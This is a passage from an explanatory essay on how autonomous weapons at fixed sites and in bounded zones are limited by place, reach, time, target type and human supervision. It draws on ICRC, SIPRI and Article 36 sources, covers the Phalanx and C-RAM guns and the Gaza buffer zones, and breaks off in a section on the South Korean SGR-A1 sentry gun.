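# Operating Limits for Autonomous Systems at Fixed Sites and in Bounded Zones

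## Fixed and bounded autonomous systems

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. Most are guns and missile batteries that protect a ship, base or city from airborne threats. Their owners have nearly always restricted them to one place or a zone with preset boundaries, to certain kinds of target, and to periods when a crew leaves them switched on. Landmines are the oldest and crudest autonomous weapons. Driverless cars operate under similar limits.

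### From switching on to ceasing fire

The US Army's Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system, or C-RAM, is a land version of the Phalanx, a ship's gun that the Navy first deployed in 1980. The Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with its own radars, and Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, describes its job as stopping missiles seconds from impact. The Army has had C-RAM in its inventory since 2005. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, record its use around the Green Zone in Iraq, where the threat was rockets and mortar shells.

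For every air defence system in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a commander decides whether to switch the system on and can stop it at any time. The land-based Centurion gun has a crew of four and an enclosed control station, according to Army Recognition's *C-RAM Centurion Phalanx*. In briefing slides from 2007, Raytheon, the gun's maker, set a minimum of two guns per site so that together they cover 360 degrees.

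Detection often starts away from the gun. The system can use separate radars that detect artillery and mortar rounds in flight, as well as its own search radar, and Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes the command software that connects these sensors. Each detected object gets a track, a running record of its position and speed. A second radar on the gun then follows the object more closely, and the computer predicts where the object will land.

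Close-in guns such as Phalanx classify targets using little information. According to SIPRI, the Phalanx computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the defended point, and how fast it is going. The gun will not engage anything outside a preset speed range, which the crew can adjust. The target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that the system treats as a target, therefore describes only how an object moves, not who launched it or why. This works at a base under mortar fire because few harmless things fly at it on a mortar shell's path at a mortar shell's speed. Larger missile systems often add an electronic check that queries an aircraft and recognises a friendly reply, which close-in guns usually lack.

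A human operator then certifies the target, according to *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (Kenney, 2012), an Army article from the base that trains the crews. A loud alarm gives soldiers a few seconds to take cover, and the gun fires hundreds of rounds to detonate the incoming shell in the air. The rounds explode at a certain altitude to reduce injuries on the ground. Raytheon claims in its slides that this ammunition eliminates collateral damage, while conceding that the standard naval rounds could be lethal. The Army's claim of reduced injuries is easier to believe, because the fragments still fall to the ground.

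The best published account of the end of the sequence is Watts and Bode's, which describes the ship version in automatic mode. The search radar picks up a threat at ten miles, and the software opens a track and assigns it a priority. The fire-control radar locks on at five miles. At about two miles the gun opens fire and keeps firing until the threat is destroyed or disabled, then switches to the next threat or ceases fire and returns to searching. The system also assesses whether it has succeeded. *Last line of defense*, the product page of the manufacturer, RTX, lists "kill assessment" among the gun's functions. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers the ten miles in about fifty seconds and the last two in about ten, and no operator has to act during that time.

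Whether a person approves the shot depends on the gun's setting. In Kenney's account, an operator certifies the target, while Raytheon advertised the same land gun as able to run with a person in the loop, autonomously, or as part of a larger system. The gun therefore meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system in one mode but not in another.

### The operating envelope

A system's operating envelope is the set of conditions under which it is permitted to act, and it has five limits. Place is where the system stands or may go. Reach is how far from there it may attack, which determines the engagement zone, the area or airspace in which it may use force. Time covers when the system may be active and for how long. Target type is the class of object it may attack. Supervision is who monitors the system and how that person can intervene. The C-RAM gun, for example, might be permitted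 to operate at one base and fire into the surrounding airspace at rockets and shells headed for the base, but only while the crew is on duty and an operator is at the console.

The list follows existing military practice fairly closely. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) found that a human sets where, when and for how long every existing autonomous weapon can operate, along with the types of target and the conditions for attack. They also describe controls on the surroundings, such as fences and warning signs around a minefield, or radio calls that tell civilian aircraft and ships to keep out. These controls matter because a limit on where a weapon can operate gives little protection if anyone can enter the area.

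Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes a test with only three factors: time, geography and discernment. This is tidier, but its single geography factor combines where the weapon is with where it can do harm. The gun on its trailer never leaves the base, but its shells and fragments do, so the hazard area (everywhere the weapon's projectiles or debris can do harm) is larger than the engagement zone.

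According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), autonomous weapons need limits because the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The user therefore has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. That is manageable for a gun that covers one patch of sky for an hour and fires only at fast incoming objects. If the gun covers a wider area, stays on for a month, or can fire at vehicles, there are too many possible strikes for anyone to assess.

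One limit can also partly compensate for the weakness of another. A looser target profile is more tolerable when a crew can stop the gun. A minefield has no crew, so civilians depend on its fence for protection. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that fences and signs ultimately failed to protect civilians, which is part of the background to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

Makers of driverless cars call their version of the envelope the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, follows the engineering standard SAE J3016 in defining it as the operating conditions under which a driving system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". Those conditions can include geography, time of day, the environment, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The University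 of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, which is safety guidance, requires a developer to show that the car drives safely inside the conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. A developer who cannot show that the car is safe enough may have to narrow the conditions further.

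Regulators can also narrow where a system may operate. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department responded to a failure to recognise a road condition by restricting where the cars could drive. This makes sense because an outsider can easily check whether a car is on a freeway, but can hardly check whether its software will recognise the next construction zone. Waymo said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, in effect using human supervision to regain access.

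A design domain describes where engineers built a car to work, while an operating envelope is a permission, which a commander may set much tighter than the hardware requires. A weapon also has a target type, which a car does not. Nobody normally tries to lure a robotaxi out of its domain, but a weapon has an enemy who may hack it, feed it false signals or present it with decoys. The ICRC cites this as a reason to think autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than comparable machines are in peacetime.

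### Automatic, autonomous and supervised

Engineers often classify machines by how sophisticated their decisions are, and SIPRI describes the usual three grades. An automatic machine follows fixed procedures in response to its sensors and cannot cope with uncertainty. Many factory robot arms are automatic, and so is a landmine, whose entire program might be to detonate if the weight on top is between two values. An automated machine copes with some variation but follows rules, so a person who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous machine, in the strict sense used by the defence researcher Andrew Williams, understands a higher-level intention and chooses how to carry it out.

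By that standard the Phalanx is not autonomous, because it runs only a few checks on speed and direction. SIPRI groups it with "automatic" air defence systems. Yet in automatic mode it selects and fires at targets without anyone's approval, and the danger to a pilot who strays in front of it does not depend on how sophisticated its software is. SIPRI found that experts dispute the boundaries between the grades and have trouble measuring which one a given system belongs to, so it looked at individual functions instead. The ICRC also goes by function, defining autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. This definition includes mines and does not require artificial intelligence, but it excludes a missile that only steers itself to a target a person chose. Governments still argue over definitions, but the functional one fits the subject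 best because it identifies the step where a person has stopped deciding.

Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, would replace the term "autonomy" with "bounded autonomy", on the view that systems have no other kind, much as the economist Herbert Simon held that people have only bounded rationality. This seems right for the weapons now in service, but it doesn't settle much, because the term covers both a gun that a crew switches on for ten minutes and a minefield that stays live for thirty years.

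That leaves the human's part, which comes in three degrees:

- With approval before each shot ("human in the loop"), the weapon may find and track the target, but it cannot fire until an operator agrees.
- With supervision and a veto ("human on the loop"), the weapon fires on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Such a weapon is operator-supervised.
- With no supervision ("human out of the loop"), nobody is in a position to intervene.

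Many air defence systems can switch between the first two degrees, so the degree depends more on the mode in use at the time than on the system itself. The second degree also covers systems with very different reaction times. The French Crotale Next Generation missile system reacts in about six seconds, which gives its operator what Watts and Bode call a "time-restricted veto". Active protection systems, which shoot down anti-tank rockets just before they hit an armoured vehicle, can react in under a millisecond. SIPRI considers that too short for a human to authorise or even supervise the shot, and in practice the crew can only control the system by turning it off beforehand. The first degree does not guarantee a good decision either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes decided to shoot down an airliner that the ship's combat system had tracked correctly.

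### The main families

Autonomous air defence is common. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defence systems in 2017, and Watts and Bode catalogued 28 such systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Guns that guard a border against people are rarer. SIPRI counted three models, one of them already retired.

| Family | What it may attack | Who supervises it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
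| Ship close-defence guns (Phalanx) | Anti-ship missiles, aircraft, helicopters, small fast boats | The ship's crew, who can override it in automatic mode | Watts and Bode |
| Base close-defence guns (land Phalanx) | Rockets, artillery shells, mortar rounds | A crew at the site; an operator certifies the target | Kenney |
| Area air defence (Patriot, Iron Dome) | Missiles, rockets and other air threats | A crew that approves each launch, or watches and can abort, depending on the threat | SIPRI |
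| Border guns (SGR-A1, Sentry Tech, Super aEgis II) | People | An operator, who takes over after detection and decides whether to fire | SIPRI |
| Sensor-fired mines | Whatever sets off the sensor | Nobody; fences and signs at most | Boulanin and colleagues |

The right-hand side of such a table is always less certain than the left. Manufacturers publish what a weapon can attack, and they like to call their products fully automatic. But each army's rules of engagement govern how it uses the automatic mode, and those rules are mostly secret. Watts and Bode also warn that the open sources on autonomy are vague and sometimes contradict each other.

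Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, describes older sensor-triggered weapons in *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* as mostly defensive, often fixed in place, close to their operators and limited by fixed target profiles. The ICRC found a similar pattern in 2025. It wrote that many autonomous weapons are fixed, almost all have a human supervisor in real time, and apart from mines they generally attack only military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. It also sees this pattern weakening as militaries invest in weapons that search for a wider range of targets. One example is the loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and dives on targets it finds.

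### What the law asks of the user

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all of these weapons, and three of its principles matter most here. Distinction requires parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to harm civilians excessively relative to the military advantage. The principle of precautions means taking feasible steps to protect civilians, according to a November 2026 Anews explainer on the treaty talks.

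These duties bind people rather than weapons, so the commander who switches on a gun has to make the legal judgement before it has detected a target. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons should attack only things whose legal status is likely to stay the same between activation and strike. An incoming mortar shell meets this standard because it is a military object whenever it arrives. People and trucks may not, since a person might surrender and a truck might change hands after the weapon is activated. The harder legal question for the base-defence gun concerns the people who live beyond the fence, under the airspace where its rounds burst.

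## Limits on place, reach and time

A base-defence gun can injure people who never come near the base, because its rounds can land far away. Anyone judging that risk has to distinguish four areas: the site, where the weapon stands; the search area, where its sensors may search; the engagement zone; and the larger hazard area.

These areas are easy to confuse. A radar does no damage itself, even though "the radar covers the whole city" sounds alarming. The ship version of the Phalanx detects missiles at about five times the range at which it opens fire, so it monitors an area roughly 25 times as large as the one it fires in.

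The hazard area is the hardest of the four to watch. A base gun's radars detect small, fast objects in the sky, but they don't show the crew whether there are people on the ground under the point where the shells burst. The commander has to find that out from patrols, cameras or a map of the neighbourhood. Even a gun that works perfectly, firing only at mortar rounds inside its engagement zone, can hurt people below.

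### How area grows with reach

A gun that covers a 90-degree sector out to 1.5 km covers a quarter of a circle, with an area of ¼ × π × 1.5², or 1.77 km². Area grows with the square of the radius, so a gun that reaches 3 km over the same angle covers 7.07 km², four times as much. In thinly settled farmland with 5 people per km², the smaller sector would hold about 9 people at any moment and the larger one about 35. Shortening the reach reduces the area more than narrowing the angle by the same proportion, since halving the reach removes three quarters of the area and halving the angle removes only half.

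Those figures cover the engagement zone, but the people at risk are those in the hazard area. Suppose fragments and stray rounds can land up to 500 m outside the sector on every side. The table adds that fringe to both sectors and compares them with a weapon that searches up to 50 km in all directions.

| Area | Size | People inside, at 5 per km² |
|---|---|---|
| 90° sector, 1.5 km radius | 1.77 km² | 9 |
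| The same sector with a 500 m fringe | 5.2 km² | 26 |
| 90° sector, 3 km radius | 7.07 km² | 35 |
| The same sector with a 500 m fringe | 13.2 km² | 66 |
| Full circle, 50 km radius | 7,850 km² | 39,000 |

Adding the fringe roughly triples the area of the small sector but does not quite double that of the large one, so shrinking the engagement zone has diminishing returns. Cutting the radius from 3 km to 1.5 km removes 75% of the engagement zone but only about 60% of the hazard area, and the fringe would remain however small the zone became. Real hazard areas are less regular, since a round that misses and fails to burst will travel much farther than a fragment.

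An average density can mislead as well. If people were scattered at random at 5 per km², the chance of finding nobody in the 1.77 km² sector would be about 1 in 7,000. At a tenth of that density, it would still be only about 41%. In reality, people cluster in farmhouses and on roads, which makes an empty sector more likely than these figures suggest but also means that one bad shot can hit a whole household.

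According to the ICRC, an attacker weighing proportionality must also count indirect harm, such as the effects of damage to critical civilian infrastructure, however far away it occurs, if it was reasonably foreseeable. If a burst over a town cuts the power to a hospital 20 km away, the commander may have to answer for what happens at the hospital.

### Why an edge needs a margin

No machine can stop at the instant a person crosses a line. A sensor has to register the crossing, a command has to reach the machine, and the machine has to come to rest, while the person keeps walking. Factory engineers deal with this using a rule from the international standard ISO 13855, which fixes how far from a dangerous machine they must put the light beam that stops it:

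S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the beam and the danger. K is the speed at which a person approaches, normally a walking pace of 1.6 m/s. T is the total time the system needs to stop. C allows for how far someone can reach past the beam before the sensor detects them. Leuze's *Orthogonal (right-angled) approach*, a sensor maker's guide, puts C at 850 mm for equipment with a resolution coarser than 40 mm. If the system takes half a second to stop, the person covers 0.8 m in that time, and adding 0.85 m for reach gives an S of 1.65 m.

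This is the 2010 version of the rule. The current version splits C into a reaching distance and an allowance for errors such as imprecise measurement. The standard is also deliberately conservative about time. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment company Pilz, tells engineers who measure T to use the highest of ten readings rather than the average.

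In *3D detection zone* (2026), the German accident insurers' body DGUV applies the new version to an example robot with a 3D sensor mounted above it. The example assumes a stopping time of 0.3 seconds and a position error of 50 mm. If the sensor can detect objects down to 70 mm, the separation has to be 1,450 mm. At 55 mm, the separation drops to 973 mm, because the sensor can then detect an arm at the elbow and only the forearm can get through undetected. The distance a person walks during the stopping time accounts for 480 mm in both cases. Most of the margin allows for what the sensor might miss, so improving the sensor can save more space than shortening the stopping time.

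A moving hazard needs a larger separation distance than a fixed one. For robots that share a workspace with people, *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives this distance as the sum of the distance the person walks, the distance the robot travels before it reacts, the robot's stopping distance, the reaching allowance, and the uncertainty in both positions.

Each of those terms has a rough counterpart in a weapon. People and vehicles move towards the zone while the crew is still deciding. An order to cease fire takes effect only after a delay, and rounds already in the air correspond to the robot's stopping distance. The system's estimates of the target's position and its own can both be wrong. A commander who wants to keep fire away from a road therefore has to draw the edge of the engagement zone well short of it.

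The margin needed depends mostly on what might be approaching. If it takes ten seconds in all to notice a mistake and stop firing, a pedestrian covers 16 m, a car at 54 km/h 150 m, and an airliner at 250 m/s 2.5 km. A margin that is generous for farmers on foot is therefore far too small for aircraft. The factory rule also relies on conditions that a battlefield lacks. In a factory, engineers can measure a robot's stopping time in advance, and the people around it mostly walk at a predictable speed and don't jam its sensors.

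The rule also assumes that a stopped machine is safe, which is not true of the two-legged robot described in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026). The robot works in a cell of 3 m by 1.5 m, with a conveyor around most of the edge and a light curtain across the open side. Cutting the power while it walks would make it fall, possibly onto someone, so breaking the light curtain instead commands it to stand still and balance. The paper does not claim full safety certification for this arrangement, because the robot's balancing software is not certified. A gun is simpler because it does no further harm itself once it stops firing, but the shells it has already fired can still do harm.

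Wide margins also create risks for the people outside, because they give them more reason to cross the line. The DGUV paper reports studies in which some workers kept well clear of a robot's detection zone while others cut through it whenever that did not slow production much. It recommends fitting the zone closely to the danger so that people are less tempted to bypass it, and warns that floor markings alone may not be enough. A weapon's zone creates the same temptation on a larger scale. If a margin takes in somebody's orchard or only well, that person has a strong reason to enter and faces far worse consequences than a factory worker who trips a light curtain.

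### How a commander's knowledge goes out of date

A commander who studies a zone at noon knows only who was there at noon. Suppose the zone is empty then and people wander in at random, on average once every four hours. The chance that nobody has entered is 78% after one hour, 37% after four hours and about 0.25% after a full day. By the next day, even perfect reconnaissance is of almost no use in judging whether the zone is empty.

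Real arrivals are less random, which can make things worse. Farmers go out at dawn and children walk home from school at the same hour, so a zone that was empty at midnight may fill up at seven. The total number of people exposed also keeps growing, even when the number present stays the same. If 9 people are in the zone at any moment and two new people arrive each hour as others leave, 11 different people will have been in the weapon's zone after an hour, 57 after a day and about 1,450 after thirty days. A larger zone exposes even more people because it has a longer edge for them to cross.

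How long an autonomous weapon stays active matters legally because the attack may begin when someone activates it. Lawyers disagree about whether it begins then or when a target sets the weapon off. The ICRC argues for activation because a human has to make the legal assessment and no human takes part after that point. This reasoning seems right, and it means that a long activation relies on old information. The ICRC wants commanders to keep gathering information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It expects circumstances to change more, and more often, as the area and duration increase.

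The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, distinguishes between knowing how a system works and knowing what will result from using it. Every autonomous weapon has somewhat unpredictable outcomes because its surroundings trigger it. Limits on area and time make those outcomes less uncertain because fewer things can happen. They don't help anyone understand how an opaque image classifier works, but they do reduce the number of objects it could misclassify.

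Time limits on the engagement zone need not apply to the search area. A crew can leave the radar searching all year and switch on permission to fire only for short periods, renewing it after checking again who is nearby. The humanoid robot's cell uses a similar rule, since after any stop the robot stays still until a person resets it. A defender can fairly object that a gun that is off most of the time is not much of a defence against attacks that come without warning. Continuous radar search helps, but renewal works badly when the warning time is shorter than the check takes, as is normal under mortar fire. The crew then has to leave the gun ready for hours and rely much more on a narrow target profile.

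Commanders can also cap the number of times the weapon may fire before someone has to re-authorise it. The cap does not update an old assessment, but it limits the damage the weapon can do based on that assessment. A minefield, by contrast, has tight limits on place and reach, a few metres around each mine, but it may remain active for decades unless the mines destroy themselves.

### Ships, loitering munitions and long-range launchers

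Many autonomous weapons in service are called "fixed", but the word refers only to the site, which matters least of the four areas to anyone who might get hit. Three kinds of weapon show that the label can be less reassuring than it sounds.

A ship's close-defence gun is fixed to the deck, so its zone moves with the ship. If the gun covers a circle of 3.2 km radius, its zone is 32 km² while the ship is at anchor. At 20 knots, the same circle passes over about 270 km² in an hour. The crew sets the zone's edge in advance, but relative to the ship, so the boats inside it keep changing. The robot calculation also applies here, because the ship's speed adds to the speed of anything coming the other way. This is manageable in open ocean, where there is little traffic and the crew, travelling with the gun, can see most of what the zone is about to reach. In a busy strait, with a gun that may attack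 small fast boats, the commander's picture of the surroundings could be out of date within minutes. It is better to describe such a zone as a corridor along the ship's planned route, with the assessment covering the whole corridor.

A loitering munition confined to a box is the reverse case, because the weapon moves within a fixed zone. A 10 km by 10 km box covers 100 km², and at 5 people per km² about 500 people live in it. The warhead may be small, but it can come down anywhere in the box, so the commander has to assess the whole box for as long as the munition is in the air.

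A geofence, a boundary stored in the navigation software, would usually keep the munition in its zone. If the geofence fails on a munition with an hour of fuel left and a speed of 100 km/h, the munition could come down up to 100 km away, whereas a gun whose sector limit fails still can't fire beyond its range. A geofenced munition therefore deserves less confidence than a short-range gun on a base, even if their zones look similar on a map. The ICRC notes that as early as 1907, governments agreed rules requiring automatic sea mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them.

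A launcher set in concrete with a 50 km reach is as fixed as the gun with the 1.5 km sector, but its zone is more than 4,000 times larger. How much this matters depends on the target type. If the launcher fires only at ballistic missiles, the main danger to people on the ground is falling debris. If it can fire at vehicles, every truck in 7,850 km² is a possible target, and no commander could say in advance which are civilian.

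"Bounded" fits the legal requirement better than "fixed" because it describes the zone rather than the mounting. Before activation, a commander should be able to draw the zone's edges on a map for the whole period and say who is likely to be inside. The short-range gun easily meets this test, and the ship meets it if it keeps to its planned route. The munition meets it only if its area is small, its flight is short and somebody has checked the ground. The long-range launcher firing at vehicles fails because nobody could know who is inside its zone, even though the edges are clear.

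### Civilians in zones declared closed

All of this is much easier if the zone has no civilians in it. The ICRC found that militaries use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or where barriers and similar measures keep them out. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina gives the example of excluding civilians for the duration of the operation. An army can quickly declare a zone closed, but it must then work continuously to keep people out.

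Israel's perimeter inside Gaza shows how far a declaration can differ from the facts. The accounts below concern soldiers and tank crews, not autonomous weapons, but a machine could easily follow the rule they describe.

Breaking the Silence, an Israeli veterans' group that collects soldiers' testimony, published an interview with a warrant officer who served in northern Gaza in early 2024. The officer said the army had declared the first 1.5 km inside the border fence a buffer zone, which troops would raze and civilians could not enter. Asked whether briefings mentioned civilians who might be in the area, the officer answered, "There is no civilian population." But the officer also described the zone as farmland and said the tanks came back with irrigation pipes caught in their tracks. The farmers who worked those fields would have had good reason to return.

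One anonymous account cannot establish what every unit was told, but the group's wider report, "The Perimeter", drew on other soldiers. The report put the depth of the zone at 800 to 1,500 m by December 2024, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Israeli soldiers describe clearance of 'kill zone' on Gaza's edge*. Middle East Eye reported that soldiers interviewed for it called the zone's borders invisible and constantly changing. People have no way of knowing that they have reached an invisible border, so it cannot keep them out.

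After the ceasefire of October 2025, Israel marked a new boundary, the "yellow line", with concrete blocks set at intervals. Farge (2026), in *UN raises alarm over Israel's killings of Gazans near armistice line*, reported that 152 of the 453 killings the UN human rights office had verified up to 5 February 2026 were near the line, and that 50 of the people killed there were women or children. The Israeli military had also moved the blocks repeatedly. "Nobody clearly knows exactly where it starts, where it ends," said Ajith Sunghay, the head of the office in the territory.

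The place where a person died does not by itself show why a soldier fired. Sunghay spoke conditionally, saying that killing people simply for being near the line "would amount to unlawful killings". By July his office was firmer. Its spokesman said in the UN's *Israeli attacks on Gaza intensify amid surge of West Bank settler violence* that the Israeli military appeared to fire routinely on Palestinians merely for being near the line, in violation of humanitarian law. Israel's military says it fires near the line to thwart militant threats, and Israeli officials describe the buffer zones as protection against another attack like that of 7 October 2023.

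The line has also moved into inhabited areas. The Times of Israel's *IDF completes Yellow Line barrier in south Gaza, strikes after troops come* reported that Israeli control had grown from 53% of the Strip at the ceasefire to around 70%, and that the army had pushed the line several hundred metres towards the coast, where some 2 million people live, many in crowded tent camps. A family in a tent 200 m outside the line can therefore end up inside the closed zone without moving. Any calculation of how fast people enter a zone has to include such people too.

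Declaring a zone closed does not make the civilians in it lawful targets. Under the rules as the ICRC sets them out, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In case of doubt, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions presumes that a person is a civilian. An object can become a military objective because of its location, as a hill does in the ICRC's example, but no such rule applies to people. If an army has good grounds to shell the hill, it must still count a shepherd on it as a civilian when weighing proportionality.

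The ICRC also says that a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain has not taken a direct part in hostilities and remains protected from attack. The same must be true of a farmer who walks past a concrete block to reach a field, which is a much less serious act.

An order to stay out may serve as a warning, and the law requires attackers to warn civilians effectively when circumstances permit. But a warning is only one of the required precautions. The attacker must still do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it turns out not to be. People stay behind after warnings because they are old or ill, they have nowhere else to go, or nobody told them.

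The best argument on the other side is that if everyone knows where the line is and nobody has an innocent reason to cross it, someone who crosses at night towards an army position probably means harm, and that soldiers would be foolish to ignore that evidence. I would accept this for a well-marked fence around an ammunition store.

The evidence gets weaker as the line becomes harder to see, moves more often and cuts people off from more of what they need, and all three conditions applied at once in Gaza.

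A human soldier can hold fire while looking for further evidence, such as whether the person is carrying a rifle or a bundle of firewood. An autonomous gun whose target profile was "any person past this line" would have no further evidence to look for. Its sensors could locate someone very precisely, but a person's location does not settle whether the gun may lawfully fire. The gun would follow the warrant officer's briefing exactly, including the false assumption that no civilians were there.

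The ICRC's condition is that civilians are in fact absent, and a commander can meet it only by checking. The commander therefore needs a visible, fixed boundary, another way for civilians to reach food, water and work, and a watch on the ground for as long as the weapon is active. A physical barrier also helps. The ditch and earth embankment that Israel has built along the southern part of the yellow line will stop people from crossing by accident, which concrete blocks with gaps between them could not do. But in satellite images reviewed by the Associated Press, some sections appeared to run outside the original line, and anyone who crosses is still presumed to be a civilian.

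## Limits on what may be attacked

A commander can rarely be sure that a zone is empty, so it matters a lot what the weapon will fire at when something enters. An autonomous weapon can only compare what its sensors measure, such as heat, weight, speed or reflected radar waves, with a target profile. It cannot detect the law's categories of "military objectives" and "combatants", so its designers have to choose a profile that stands in for the target.

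*Target profiles* (2020), a discussion paper by Article 36, a British group that scrutinises weapons, compares shelling with laying mines. A gunner who shells a crossroads chooses the place and time because he believes the enemy is there. Someone who lays a mine chooses only a target profile, meaning a kind of thing to attack, and the mine explodes whenever something fits it. Nobody checks what is there before the explosion, so the result depends on how closely the profile matches what the user meant to attack.

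### Narrow and broad profiles

A target profile often matches the intended military targets poorly. In Article 36's example, an anti-personnel mine explodes under anything heavier than 10 kg, which includes soldiers but also farmers, most children and many animals. An anti-vehicle mine needs more than 150 kg. This narrower profile excludes nearly everyone on foot, but it still doesn't distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones such as school buses.

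The base-defence gun has a much better profile, since few harmless things move like a mortar shell. But a weapon with a narrow profile may fail to engage a real threat that doesn't quite fit, such as a missile flying below the preset minimum speed. Users therefore have some reason to want broader profiles, which require tighter control over where the weapon operates.

Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. Suppose it carries one warhead, the area it searches contains 4 enemy armoured vehicles and 36 civilian cars, and it is equally likely to find any of them first. It has a 90% chance of hitting a civilian car. In a stretch of desert with the same 4 armoured vehicles and no other traffic, the chance is zero. Civilian traffic also removes most of the weapon's military value, since nine in ten such weapons would miss the enemy.

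A commander can make this calculation only if someone has found out what else fits the profile. A developer who has tested the heat sensor only on armoured vehicles should not tell the army that it targets only armoured vehicles. The ICRC goes further and says that activating such a weapon without knowing which other objects could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack, which the law prohibits. The profile must also stay the same after activation, because if the software revises it in the field, the weapon is in effect no longer the one the commander approved.

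Some participants in the UN talks have suggested adding a second profile of things to spare, so that the weapon does not fire if it detects an ambulance, for example. Article 36 points out that this could reverse the presumption of civilian status, because a list of exceptions protects only the civilians whom the sensors can recognise. The second profile would be less harmful as an extra check on a target profile that was already narrow.

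### Military objectives by nature

Under the First Additional Protocol, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The law has no list of lawful targets by shape.

A military objective by nature is an object that contributes to military action because of what it is, such as a weapon, a military radar or a warship. Other objects are military objectives only in certain circumstances. The ICRC's examples are a hotel temporarily housing troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Sensors can measure much about what an object is, but much less about who is using it and almost nothing about what they intend. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking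 military objectives by nature.

An attack on an incoming missile is easy to justify because, like a mortar shell, the missile remains a weapon until it arrives and has nobody inside. Checking that its path ends at the base also provides most of the evidence that stopping it would bring a military advantage.

A tank is also a military objective by nature, and few civilian vehicles resemble one. SIPRI reports that the British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile, which searches an assigned area for armoured vehicles, can reportedly use radar images to reject buses, cars and buildings. But a tank's shape doesn't show some facts that matter legally. Destroying a wreck may bring no military advantage, and a crew climbing out to surrender is protected even though the tank's shape hasn't changed.

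Trucks are much worse targets. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant for utility trucks carrying enemy soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Better sensors would only partly help. Suppose an army borrows a farmer's truck to take soldiers to the front for two hours a day. On the ICRC's reading, the truck is a military objective during those two hours and probably at no other time, so even a weapon that could recognise that exact truck might attack it at the wrong time.

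A purpose-built attack drone is a military objective by nature, but a shop-bought quadcopter becomes one only through its use. A hobbyist filming the coast may fly the same model as a soldier looking for targets, and the two drones could look identical on radar. The flight path is some evidence of use, as is flying near the base despite a well-publicised ban, but a hobbyist can miss the announcement or lose control of the drone. The law also protects the hobbyist's property. Still, a mistake about a drone usually destroys only the drone, while a mistake about a truck can kill everyone in it, so it is reasonable to accept weaker evidence for shooting at a drone, provided that the rounds and debris come down somewhere safe.

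The label "military by nature" does not resolve every question about attacking a crewed aircraft. A fighter jet is military by nature and an airliner is not, but both appear on radar as large, fast metal objects. The fighter might also belong to the defender's own side, since the label describes what the object is, not who owns it. Armies class missiles, vehicles and aircraft as materiel targets rather than personnel, but that distinction concerns what the weapon looks for, and an attack on a materiel target may still kill people, such as the fighter's pilot. The ICRC (2021), quoting its joint study with SIPRI, accepts that the ethical concerns about machines targeting people could also apply to military aircraft, vehicles and buildings with people inside.

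### The South Korean sentry gun

A few weapons look for people directly. South Korea unveiled one in September 2006, the SGR-A1, a robotic sentry that Samsung Techwin had developed for the government. *South Korean "gun-toting sentries" to protect, serve* (Farivar, 2006) reported that the government expected to buy 1,000 at $200,000 each. The Commerce Ministry said the robot could fire a machine gun or rubber bullets, according to The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border*. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) reported that its software could tell humans from animals and other objects.

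The fullest account of the sentry's abilities comes from an admirer, Velez-Green (2015), who wrote in *The South Korean Sentry* that it could spot people two miles away by day and one mile away at night, call out warnings, recognise some gestures of surrender and fire to 800 metres. Samsung's engineers had programmed it to identify any human in the demilitarised zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas as an enemy. Its target profile was therefore "a person", and the designers relied on the location to ensure that the person was a soldier.

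In 2007 the leader of the Samsung team, Myung Ho Yoo, said that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot could fire without human approval, but the word "should" is weak evidence for that. He also cites descriptions of an autonomous mode from a university report for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news outlets.

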